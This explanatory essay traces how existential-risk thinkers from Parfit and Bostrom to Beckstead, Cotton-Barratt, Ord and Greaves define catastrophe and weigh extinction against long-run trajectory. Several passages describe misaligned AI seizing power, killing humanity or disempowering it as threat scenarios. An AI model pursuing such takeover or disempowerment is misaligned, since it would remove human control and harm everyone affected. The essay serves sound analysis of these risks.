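# Should existential-risk analysis target human extinction or the long-run trajectory?

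## Extinction, existential catastrophe and trajectory

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out early, or that something will permanently ruin its long-term prospects while people survive. The philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers who study such risks worry most about new technologies, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. They disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Some mean the death of every human being. Others care more about humans permanently losing control of their own affairs. Still others care more about how good the whole future turns out to be, and see extinction as only one of the things that could make it worse.

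Part of this disagreement is about what the terms mean. The rest is about facts and values, and would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions.

### The vocabulary

Human extinction means the death of every human, with no descendants or uploads (people who agreed to have their minds copied into a computer) left. The end of Earth-originating civilisation means that no technological civilisation of any kind continues from Earth. Humans could die out without ending Earth-originating civilisation, because machines might carry on or evolution might produce a replacement. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of an evolved replacement at better than even if most other mammals survive, since the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

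Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of the good future that was possible. Most writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, on which Earth-originating intelligent life either goes extinct prematurely or suffers a drastic and permanent loss of its potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, using "humanity" as shorthand for something like "Earth-originating intelligent life".

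In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why the definition refers to "premature" extinction and to "intelligent life" instead of humans. The extinction must be premature because the heat death of the universe will eventually end all life, whatever anyone does. Greaves also argues that humans matter so much from an impartial standpoint because of their intelligence and unusually high capacity for well-being, and a later species or a machine might have both. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), makes the point with an imaginary species, *Gedanken experimentus*, which evolves from us over millions of years and is wiser, fitter and more altruistic. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists in this scenario, but it would be perverse to call that a disaster. It is not human extinction in the sense above either,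 because our descendants are alive and doing well.

A trajectory change is a lasting change, large or small, in how good the future is. The wiki entry *Trajectory change* on the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, describes it as a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future. An existential catastrophe is therefore a drastic trajectory change for the worse. A constitution that made every later century slightly fairer would also be a trajectory change, though a much smaller one.

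Lock-in is a state of the world that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The state may be good or bad, and people may be able to change it but never want to. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill prefers a looser definition, due to Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which some feature of the future locks in at the moment when uncertainty about how it will finally turn out falls sharply. Under this definition, society can still change a great deal afterwards, as long as that moment narrowed down where it will end up.

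Two more terms concern power. AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from those people meant them to have, seize effectively all power from humans. Disempowerment happens when humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. Takeover is one route to disempowerment. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, mentions another that involves no seizure of power, in which AI spreads into so many parts of life that the world becomes too complex for people to understand and steer. Bales also distinguishes three conditions that the word "disempowerment" can cover. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power, so that others can make people do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning in it. Disenfranchisement is humanity's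 loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and it comes closest to disempowerment as defined here. Bales thinks disenfranchisement also makes extinction more likely, because it removes the safeguard that many of the people who now make the major decisions care whether humanity continues.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future are a key moral priority. A strong version, which *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) takes as its starting point, holds that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is how they affect that future. Because the future is uncertain, longtermists usually compare actions by expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

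Suppose, for illustration, that a flourishing future scores 100, extinction scores zero, and humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to flourish. The expected value of the future is then 90. A policy that raises the chance of survival to 91 per cent adds one point. A policy that makes the flourishing future 2 per cent better without changing the chance of survival adds 1.8 points (0.9 × 2), so it does more good by this measure. Other numbers would reverse the result, and much of the dispute about extinction and trajectory is over which numbers are realistic.

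### Four outcomes

The labels come apart when one applies them to cases. Suppose that one of the following happens this century.

| Outcome | Human extinction? | End of Earth-originating civilisation? | Does humanity lose control? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone and no successor arises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the lost future would have been good |
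| An AI kills everyone and settles space | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on what the AI builds |
| An AI takes control but keeps humans as we keep giant pandas | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the AI's future is worth little |
| Humans stay in charge under a permanent dictatorship | No | No | No, though most individuals do | Yes, if the loss is drastic |

Only the last column gives trouble, and it does so because "existential catastrophe" contains a judgement of value where the other labels merely describe.

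The pandemic is easy to classify because it satisfies Bostrom's definition, Ord's, and the narrower one that Greaves regards as the best available if one insists on extinction alone, which is the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. It would count even if an unrelated alien civilisation were thriving elsewhere, because the loss would be just as large in absolute terms. But some people deny that the loss would be enormous. They may include those who give very strong priority to reducing suffering and those who believe that humans do other animals more harm than human lives are worth. It is also unclear what "person-affecting" theories, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, imply about people who never come to exist. Someone with such views can agree that the pandemic is human extinction but deny that it is an existential catastrophe, and still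 apply that term to a worldwide tyranny.

If existential catastrophe simply meant the extinction of the human species, an AI that killed everyone and then settled space would be one. On Bostrom's definition, the answer is less clear. If the AI counts as intelligent life originating on Earth, then such life has not gone extinct, and the answer depends on whether its potential for desirable development has survived. Greaves holds that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successor has the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Even replacement by an AI that feels nothing might not be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives, but a galaxy full of machinery that nobody experiences or enjoys would be one. Someone who has a special concern for humans, rather than an impartial view,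 has every reason to call the outcome a catastrophe whatever the machines go on to build, and killing eight billion people is an atrocity by any ordinary standard.

The comparison with giant pandas comes from *Beyond Existential Risk*, which classes the case as an existential catastrophe without extinction. That classification depends on the stipulation that the AI creates a future of near-zero value while conserving *Homo sapiens* as a curiosity. If the AI instead filled space with flourishing minds and kept people in comfort, it would no longer be obvious whether the case met Bostrom's definition. Humans would be wholly disenfranchised in either version, but they need not be incapacitated or even much interfered with. Bales observes that sufficiently advanced systems would gain little from human labour and face little threat from human resistance, so they would have little motive to order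 people about. Bales also leaves open whether every form of disempowerment is undesirable, which is one reason to distinguish disempowerment from catastrophe.

Under the permanent dictatorship, nearly everyone is powerless, but humanity is not disenfranchised, because a human being still decides what happens. Greaves and *Beyond Existential Risk* both list a stable global totalitarian regime among the existential catastrophes, and Greaves describes the typical case as one in which most future people live in very poor conditions. But the Forethought paper points out that such a society might be anywhere between the worst possible and the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. On Greaves's preferred definition, a loss is drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where the threshold could be either 90 or 50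 per cent. A regime that removed 60 per cent would then be an existential catastrophe only at the 50 per cent threshold. A regime that removed 5 per cent would be a trajectory change for the worse but not an existential catastrophe, although 5 per cent of a vast future might be more than everything humans have achieved so far.

### Three questions

People who argue about these cases often fail to distinguish between what the word should mean, what analysts should estimate, and what anyone should work to prevent.

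How to define "existential catastrophe" is a matter of convenience and clarity. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for disasters that everyone survives. If the complaint is sound, though, it shows only that the broader class of disasters needs another name. Whether a dictatorship is classed as an existential catastrophe doesn't affect how bad or how likely it is.

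Estimates of existential risk depend heavily on which outcome is being estimated. In an EA Forum exchange in May 2026, Hutchinson (2026) asked in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* for explanations of the shift, and MacAskill replied with several probabilities. He put the chance that an event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1 per cent, and the chance that an event by 2100 meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at over 50 per cent, though lower if the effect must also be predictable. If AI did disempower humanity, he thought it more likely than not, perhaps 80 per cent or more, that the human species would still exist after 2100. These are one philosopher's guesses in a comment thread, and other participants questioned them. The estimates are consistent with one another, but a reader who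 saw only the first would get a very different impression of the danger than one who saw only the second.

An estimate alone doesn't settle what to work on, which also depends on how bad the outcome would be, whether effort would change it, and how many people are already working on it. Hutchinson accepts that extreme concentration of power might matter enormously, but has leaned towards preventing extinction, on the grounds that the effects of most attempts to influence the distant future fade, while extinction plainly lasts. A broad concept is consistent with a narrow priority. MacAskill thinks that people in the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put ten to a hundred times more money and labour into AI safety than into preventing a few humans from using AI to seize power, and he treats the imbalance as a reason to shift some effort.

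Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he calls Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. One can accept his definition without accepting this rule about priorities. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, quotes both and disputes only the rule. Beckstead argues that the best thing to do depends mainly on how our actions are expected to change humanity's development trajectory, and that existential catastrophes are not the only things that change it.

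### What AI changes

For most of the older dangers, these distinctions made little difference in practice. An asteroid or pandemic that killed everyone would end human lives, human control and human civilisation together, and Earth-originating civilisation could resume only if another intelligent species evolved. An AI that replaced humanity would end human control without ending civilisation. MacAskill expects that in essentially all cases where AI disempowers humanity, it will go on to settle space. He concludes in his reply to Hutchinson that AI safety concerns who guides the future rather than whether there is one.

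This is awkward for anyone who holds that the survival of civilisation is the only thing we can affect for the very long run. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that such a person has no long-run reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals that people intend, because civilisation would continue even if the AI killed every human. Takeover is a long-run loss only if the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill suspects that most readers will think it would be. But in the essay for Forethought, he asks why people who feel entitled to that judgement should refuse to say whether a future under American hegemony would be better or worse than one under Chinese hegemony, since both are judgements about the quality of a civilisation that will exist in any case. One possible answer is that human-directed futures resemble each other far more than any of them resembles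 an AI-directed one. MacAskill grants that this may be so, but replies that human-directed futures that look equally plausible today probably still differ enormously in value.

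## From preventing extinction to preserving potential, 1984 to 2013

In the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before it, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would say the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed the difference between killing 99 per cent and killing everyone is much greater.

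According to the EA Forum's wiki entry *Derek Parfit*, his reason is that only the war that kills everyone also prevents all future generations from existing. Suppose the world has five billion people, roughly its population when Parfit was writing. The 99 per cent war kills 4.95 billion of them. Killing everyone adds another 50 million deaths and prevents the lives of all the people who would have been born later. If each life counts equally, this second loss is greater than the first, as Parfit claimed, as long as the survivors would have had more than 4.9 billion descendants. Even if the population stayed at 50 million and each person lived for eighty years, they would pass that total in a little under 8,000 years, and Parfit expected the Earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years.

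The comparison depends on humanity surviving long after the 99 per cent war. If the war only delayed extinction by two or three centuries, too few people would live afterwards to outweigh the 4.95 billion deaths, and the common view of which difference is greater would be correct.

It also assumes that something is lost when people never come to exist. Parfit named two groups who would think so. Classical utilitarians would agree with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick that destroying mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime, because it would so vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. Others care most about what Sidgwick called the ideal goods (the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community) and expect the highest achievements in these to come in future centuries. But someone who wants as much happiness as possible, or the greatest science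 and art, should also mind if humanity survives for a billion years in misery or ignorance. Parfit's example doesn't raise this issue because its three outcomes differ only in how many people die.

### Widening the target

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) added such futures to the definition of the problem. He classified risks by scope, or how many people they threaten, and by intensity, or how badly they affect each person. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

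Bostrom uses "terminal" more broadly than "fatal". For an individual, he also counts permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal, because they leave the person alive but with radically less chance of the life they hoped for. If the same can happen to humankind, then a species can suffer a terminal outcome while its members live on. His definition of existential risk therefore covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as annihilation. By 2013 he had qualified the 2002 wording, requiring that the extinction be "premature" and the lost development "desirable".

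Because this definition requires permanence, it doesn't cover every great disaster. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be extremely horrible, but Bostrom classifies it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He excludes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan for the same reason, although it might well be terminal for the cities involved.

He then divided existential disasters into four kinds. In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings with far greater abilities and longer lives than ours. In a shriek, a posthuman society arises but achieves only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything that we value. Bostrom thought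 crunches much less likely than bangs, and he gave shrieks a substantial probability. He also thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. This was a subjective judgement about all four kinds together, so it is not a probability of human extinction.

A badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, appears on this list twice. In the bang, it is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, it takes over and carries out whatever faulty goals its programmers gave it. The two are hard to separate. A machine with the wrong goals controls the future in both cases, and even in the bang an intelligence that originated on Earth survives, unless the calculator is too narrow to count as one. The wider definition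 still correctly classifies the bang as an existential catastrophe, because the calculator has destroyed the potential for anything better, and it matters little to that classification whether anyone remains alive.

Bostrom acknowledged that, with this wider target, nobody can say which futures are shrieks without first saying what is desirable. In his example, if a posthuman future is desirable in large part because the people alive today get to enjoy it, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, since nearly all of them would be dead by then unless medicine could extend their lives or preserve them for later revival. He called this a profound problem about value and did not try to resolve it. One can recognise Parfit's total war without such a judgement, but one still needs a theory of value to say how bad it is.

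The same paper contains the first statement of Maxipok, in which any outcome without an existential disaster counts as "okay". Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, and acknowledged that there are other moral objectives. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Since nobody can remove the risk of extinction entirely, every action has imminent extinction as its worst case, and under maximin we should all just enjoy the time we have left. Maxipok takes the probability of disaster into account. But it treats every "okay" outcome as good enough, which later became the main point of dispute.

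### The cost of delay and the cost of failure

A year later, Bostrom (2003) argued for the rule in *Astronomical Waste*. He began by estimating how much value goes unrealised for every moment that humanity delays settling space. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. With technology that researchers have outlined but nobody has built, the resources of each star might support 10⁴² computer operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star might support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

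A more cautious version of the estimate doesn't assume that a person could exist in a computer. If an average star could sustain ten billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom remarks that the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge.

He concludes from this that reducing existential risk should take priority over speed, though for a few paragraphs he treats it as an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Delay would take away only a small fraction of the time in which humanity could use the stars, while failure would take away all of it. Since galaxies last for billions of years and our actions might delay settlement by years or decades, he holds that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

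He doesn't spell out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let V be the value that a space-faring civilisation produces each year and T the number of years for which it can go on producing it. Delaying settlement by d years then loses V × d. Raising the probability of success by an amount p gains p × V × T. The two are equal when

d = p × T.

If T is one billion years and p is one percentage point (0.01), the break-even delay is ten million years. The break-even delay increases with T. It also increases as the chance of success falls, because delay makes no difference in futures where humanity never reaches the stars. If the initial chance of success were only 50 per cent, the break-even delay would be nearly twenty million years. A ten-year delay would break even if it cut the risk by about one part in a hundred million.

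The comparison between speed and safety depends on how long the future could be and how much people can change the risk. The annual value, V, has dropped out of the result, so the comparison is the same whether each second of delay means 10²⁹ fewer lives, ten trillion fewer or ten fewer. The enormous numbers of lives do, however, make both speed and safety look more important than anything that helps only the present generation.

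Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". His argument also works for any other view that doesn't discount a person's welfare because many others are also well off or because it comes later. It is enough that some significant part of what is good adds up in this way, and a modest discount for time need not change the conclusion. The conclusion can also hold for someone who values noble character or beauty instead of happiness.

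The case is less clear for a person-affecting utilitarian, whose obligations are to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom says that, on this view, sudden extinction would be bad mainly because it would take perhaps forty years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He considers that loss very important but not dominant, comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. But he argues there might be at least a 1 per cent chance that some people already alive will live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, with vastly extended lives and minds. If the benefit to them would be large enough, existential risk again becomes a leading concern, but so does speed, since those people must still be alive when the technology arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

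Two other assumptions bear more directly on extinction and trajectory. The first is that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could presumably provide at least minimally favourable conditions. This is enough to show that an empty universe would be a great loss, but it leaves open how good the lives would be. The calculation counts only the number of lives, so its result is the same whether they are barely worthwhile or wonderful. The second assumption is that nobody else would use the stars if we did not. Bostrom chose the Virgo Supercluster partly with this in mind, noting that the larger the region, the less certain it is that no other civilisation will have settled parts of it before we could get there.

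Bostrom is also not entirely consistent about what "safety" means. In the abstract, he describes it as the probability that colonisation will eventually occur. By that standard, an AI that killed everyone and then covered the galaxies with worthless machinery would be a success. He clearly didn't intend this, since he wants worthwhile lives and repeats his 2002 definition of existential risk, which includes the drastic loss of potential. But the slip was easy to make in 2003, when it was natural to think of reaching the stars and making good use of them as one achievement. Later writers have also changed how his title is used. According to the wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, people who cite astronomical waste in support of longtermism usually mean the value lost through failed or flawed expansion, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost through delay.

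### The four classes of 2013

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gave a tidier classification of existential risks, based on technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum achievable. The four classes are different ways of failing to achieve a good future at that level. They correspond roughly to the four kinds of disaster from 2002, and AI could produce any of them.

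| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest kind in 2002 | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Bang | A superintelligence kills everyone while converting the solar system into a calculator |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch | A powerful but limited AI prevents all further progress |
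| Flawed realisation | Humanity's civilisation reaches maturity in a way that is irremediably bad | Shriek | An AI with faulty goals takes over and makes almost nothing of value |
| Subsequent ruination | Civilisation reaches maturity with good prospects, then permanently loses them | Whimper | Well-designed AI helps to build a flourishing society, which a later war between AI factions destroys |

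Permanent stagnation is the hardest class to illustrate with AI. In a note to his list of crunches in 2002, Bostrom considered a badly programmed superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. This would be a crunch only if the machine were rather limited. If it were advanced enough to count as a form of posthumanity itself, the outcome would be a shriek, because a highly developed civilisation would exist, though an undesirable one. The classification therefore depends on how capable the machine is, although this would make little difference to the people it held back.

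Gradual decay raises a similar question. Bostrom argued in 2002 that evolution among digital minds could be very fast, because they can copy themselves almost instantly and modify themselves at will. Minds that spend some of their resources on hobbies, such as play or art, would fall behind those that spend everything on growth. If property rights were nearly perfect across cosmic distances, the hobbyists would keep what they had and only shrink as a share of the whole. Without such rights, they might disappear. Society could prevent this by taxing those without hobbies, but only if every part of it cooperated, because any group that refused would outcompete the rest. He concluded that the only remedy may be a single highest authority, which could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. If the civilisation had good prospects at maturity and only later failed to arrange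 this, the decay is subsequent ruination. If it was heading for decay from the moment it matured, flawed realisation seems the better label.

In the same paper, Bostrom restated Maxipok much as before, but clarified that it applies whenever we act out of an "impersonal" concern for humankind as a whole. It therefore doesn't require parents to neglect their children for the sake of humanity's distant future. Anyone who follows the rule must treat all four classes of existential catastrophe as failures and every other outcome as OK.

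### Beckstead's substitution

Beckstead accepted most of the reasoning that leads to Maxipok. In his version, the first premise is that the expected size of humanity's future influence is astronomically great. It follows that the expected value of the future is too, and that what matters most is to maximise humanity's long-term potential. The next premise is that some of our actions reduce existential risk by amounts that aren't ridiculously small. The conclusion is that the best thing to do depends primarily on how our actions affect existential risk.

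Beckstead objects to the final inference. He argues that some of our actions also change humanity's development trajectory by amounts that aren't ridiculously small. Replacing "reduce existential risk" with "change our development trajectory" in the last steps therefore works just as well, and leads to the conclusion that the best thing to do depends primarily on how our actions change the trajectory. This conclusion is safer because it includes the original one as a special case. In a later restatement, Beckstead adds that the argument really shows that the welfare of future people far outweighs short-term considerations, and that astronomical waste may take the form of a lower quality of life instead of a smaller population.

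The reconstruction of Bostrom's ten million years supports him. A change that makes every year of the settled future 1 per cent better is worth a delay of about 0.01 × T, which is again ten million years if T is a billion. The reasoning that puts safety ahead of speed therefore also puts a small lasting improvement ahead of speed, by nearly the same margin, but it does not show whether safety or improvement should come first.

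Much depends on whether a small improvement could last. Beckstead distinguishes trajectory changes from two more familiar kinds of benefit. When someone cures a child's blindness, the fairly predictable effects on the child and the family are proximate benefits. When the child grows up and adds slightly to the country's economy, development speeds up a little. A trajectory change has to alter the long-run outcome. Edison's light bulb probably doesn't qualify, since someone else would have invented one before long. The founding of Christianity and the drafting of the US Constitution are better candidates, because the result could easily have been different and then became hard to undo. The typewriter keyboard layout is a minor example, since people learned it, manufacturers kept making it, and changing it now would cost more than it is worth.

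Beckstead thinks it is usually reasonable to assume that future people, who will be richer and better informed, can fix whatever we get wrong, but not where the change affects people's values. If social norms shift, later generations may not agree that there is a problem. In other cases they may agree but find that a bad standard has become too expensive to replace. His historical examples have lasted for centuries, or at most a couple of millennia, and he says he is interested in effects much more persistent than the usual cases of path dependence. The examples make lasting influence easier to imagine, but a constitution's survival for two hundred years is weak evidence about what could last for a billion.

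He concedes that preventing extinction would be far better than improving social norms in a way that makes the future one millionth better. But he argues that the bigger problem is not always the better one to work on. Parfit's comparison can't settle which problem to choose, because it covers only how much worse it would be to lose everyone than nearly everyone. A donor or a government also needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve.

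Beckstead also drew a less secure practical conclusion. Since few people can foresee which particular events will shape the distant future, he thought his argument favoured broad efforts, such as improving education, science and political systems and spreading humanitarian values. But if, as he says, nobody could have predicted the consequences of the life of Jesus, it is hard to be confident that a better school system will have good effects in the distant future. He grants that estimating the size of such effects would be extremely difficult. Both positions can also support broad efforts. Bostrom pointed out that Maxipok is neutral between direct methods, like asteroid defence, and indirect ones, so a follower of Maxipok could support the same schools in the hope that a wiser society would be less likely to destroy itself.

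### What Maxipok needs

Beckstead sent his argument to Bostrom before publishing it, and Bostrom wrote a reply. Bostrom first observed that weakening a principle can always make it more likely to be correct, but that this process ends with something like "do what is best", which is certainly true but unhelpful. He then noted that existential risk already covers many trajectory changes, since it includes becoming permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state.

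His main answer was that existential risk is a more useful concept the more sharply the likely scenarios divide into very good ones and very bad ones. If many roughly equally plausible scenarios instead vary continuously in how good they are, the concept is less useful and one has to use a more complicated calculation. In support of the sharp division, he wrote that extinction is "quite dichotomous" and that there is "a thought" that many sufficiently good civilisations would converge over time on the best path.

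Two invented cases show how much this matters. In both, the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, extinction is worth zero, and the best possible future is worth 100. In the first case, surviving civilisations all end up between 98 and 100, with an average of 99. Eliminating the extinction risk would add 9.9 points of expected value, while making every surviving civilisation perfect would add only 0.9. Maxipok is therefore excellent advice in this case. In the second case, surviving civilisations are spread evenly between zero and 100, with an average of 50. Eliminating the extinction risk would add 5 points, but raising the average surviving civilisation from 50 to 60 would add 9. Multiplying every value by 10³⁸ would not change these comparisons.

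So the argument from "the future is vast" to "reduce existential risk first" needs the further premise that almost all the futures we might bring about are worth either very little or nearly as much as possible. *Beyond Existential Risk*, the 2026 formal critique of Maxipok, calls this premise Dichotomy. The argument also requires that we can shift probability from the bad futures to the good ones, which hardly anyone in this debate denies.

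Bostrom could answer that the second case overstates the difference, since a surviving civilisation worth 3 out of 100 has suffered an existential catastrophe, and rescuing it counts as reducing existential risk. That is fair, and Maxipok therefore recommends a good deal of work on values and institutions, but the reply doesn't cover the improvement from 50 to 60. Stretching the definition to count every lasting loss as a catastrophe would reduce the rule to doing whatever is best for the long run, the sterile principle he complained about. Maxipok has to leave out some improvements to give distinctive advice, which is safe only if those improvements are small.

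Bostrom's two considerations do not carry equal weight. Because extinction is dichotomous, one very bad outcome stands apart from the others, but this does not show how the surviving civilisations are distributed, which is where the two invented cases differ. That part of the premise depends entirely on the idea that good civilisations converge, which Bostrom mentions in the reply but does not defend. He even says that features of the world such as global values and the ability to coordinate may vary more or less continuously and affect the long-term outcome to a corresponding degree.

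Beckstead agreed that convergence is a key question. The more confident one is that civilisations which survive long enough approach the best possible outcome, the more useful the concept of existential risk is. But he argued that without high confidence in convergence, the astronomical waste argument alone can't establish that reducing existential risk is more important than other lasting improvements. He still regarded targeted work on existential risk as a promising cause, but thought that whether it was the best one probably depended on many messy details about specific opportunities.

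## Competing definitions and doubts about survival, 2015 to 2025

Beckstead and Bostrom disagreed about what to do, but they used the same definition of existential risk. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord applied that definition to two imaginary dictatorships.

In one scenario, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano fills the air with ash, farming fails for decades and everybody dies. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe is the eruption. But the regime has already done most of the damage by then, and after the takeover humanity was bound to go extinct eventually. Bostrom's definition puts the catastrophe at the takeover, because that is when humanity permanently loses its potential.

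The other dictatorship leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, and here Bostrom's definition gives no clear answer. The takeover seems to be an existential catastrophe, since it is exactly the kind of event we should try to avoid. But if we call it one and humanity then escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever we care about.

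Suppose a free future is worth 100, a permanent tyranny is worth nothing, and a takeover leaves a 1 per cent chance of escape. The takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 1. If the escape route later closes, expected value falls from 1 to zero. Each event removes all or nearly all of the expected value that remained, so both are existential catastrophes, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept. But closing the escape route removes only about a hundredth as much value as the takeover did, so counting existential catastrophes is a poor way to measure how much value has been lost.

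If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of one "existential hope".

### Greaves's four approaches

Greaves compares this definition with three alternatives. The four define existential catastrophe by extinction, by the value an event actually destroys, by the expected value it destroys, and by the potential it destroys.

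Greaves's preferred extinction-based definition is the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. It rightly excludes a case in which the Earth becomes uninhabitable after people have established flourishing settlements on other planets, which isn't terrible because where people live doesn't matter in itself. But it misses disasters that leave survivors. A nuclear war might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever emerging again. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. She thinks that premature extinction is a useful concept but that analysts also need a broader one.

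The **actual value** definition says an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, which leaves out things that don't depend on us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. The definition correctly covers a dictatorship that turns out to be permanent, even though nobody could be certain of that at the time.

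The definition has a stranger result in ordinary life. Suppose you help somebody across the road. This slightly changes the timing of later events, and so changes which people are born, and a century later one of them establishes a permanent worldwide tyranny. Under the definition, helping that person was an existential catastrophe. We could exclude this case by requiring a catastrophe to be terrible in itself, apart from its later effects. But that would exclude the central examples too, because most of what makes extinction or a permanent tyranny so bad is also spread over the whole future. Greaves doesn't think the road-crossing case is fatal to the definition, because refusing to help could just as easily have led to a tyranny, and nobody has any reason to spend money preventing either. She regards the definition as reasonable, but thinks that if we exclude the case by requiring the loss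 to be predictable, it is more natural to define the term by expected value directly.

**Expected value.** This is the approach that Greaves favours. Let E be the expected value of the future on the present evidence, E(C) its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) its expected value if humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

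where α is a large fraction, such as 50 or 90 per cent. In other words, the event must be nearly as bad as extinction, or worse. The definition easily covers the dictatorship with a slight chance of escape, since an event can remove most of the expected value without making recovery impossible.

It is harder to say how to calculate E(C). Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, while a resistance movement still reasonably hopes to overthrow it. The public then discovers the truth. Suppose the future is worth 100 if the resistance wins and 5 if the regime is permanent, and that people had put the chance of permanence at 10 per cent. The expected value before the discovery is 90.5. If E(C) is the value people should expect once they know the truth, it is 5. The discovery then removes 94 per cent of expected value and qualifies as an existential catastrophe,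 even though, intuitively, the catastrophe was the takeover and the discovery only revealed how bad it was.

Greaves therefore prefers counterfactual imaging, which means supposing that C happens while holding fixed whatever C wouldn't cause. Finding evidence of a permanent regime doesn't make the regime permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 10 per cent, expected value stays at 90.5, and the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe.

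Events that everyone already knows about raise a further difficulty. If a permanent tyranny began in 2010, the evidence available in 2023 already includes it, so supposing that it happened makes no difference to expected value. Greaves suggests that it was a catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead use objective chances, since the chance that a regime will last can be close to 100 per cent even if nobody knows it. But if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, then at the level of particles the actual future always had a chance of 100 per cent. The relevant chances would have to be more like the one President Kennedy meant when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves thinks this could work, but prefers to use evidence because it is unclear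 which level of description should supply the chances.

Ord's 2020 definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, covers both extinction and permanent tyranny and is much easier to remember than an inequality. But it has a problem if potential means the value of the best future that remains possible. A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow would then destroy none of our potential, because the best future would still be possible. Taken literally, even extinction might not destroy it, since an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could bring everyone back.

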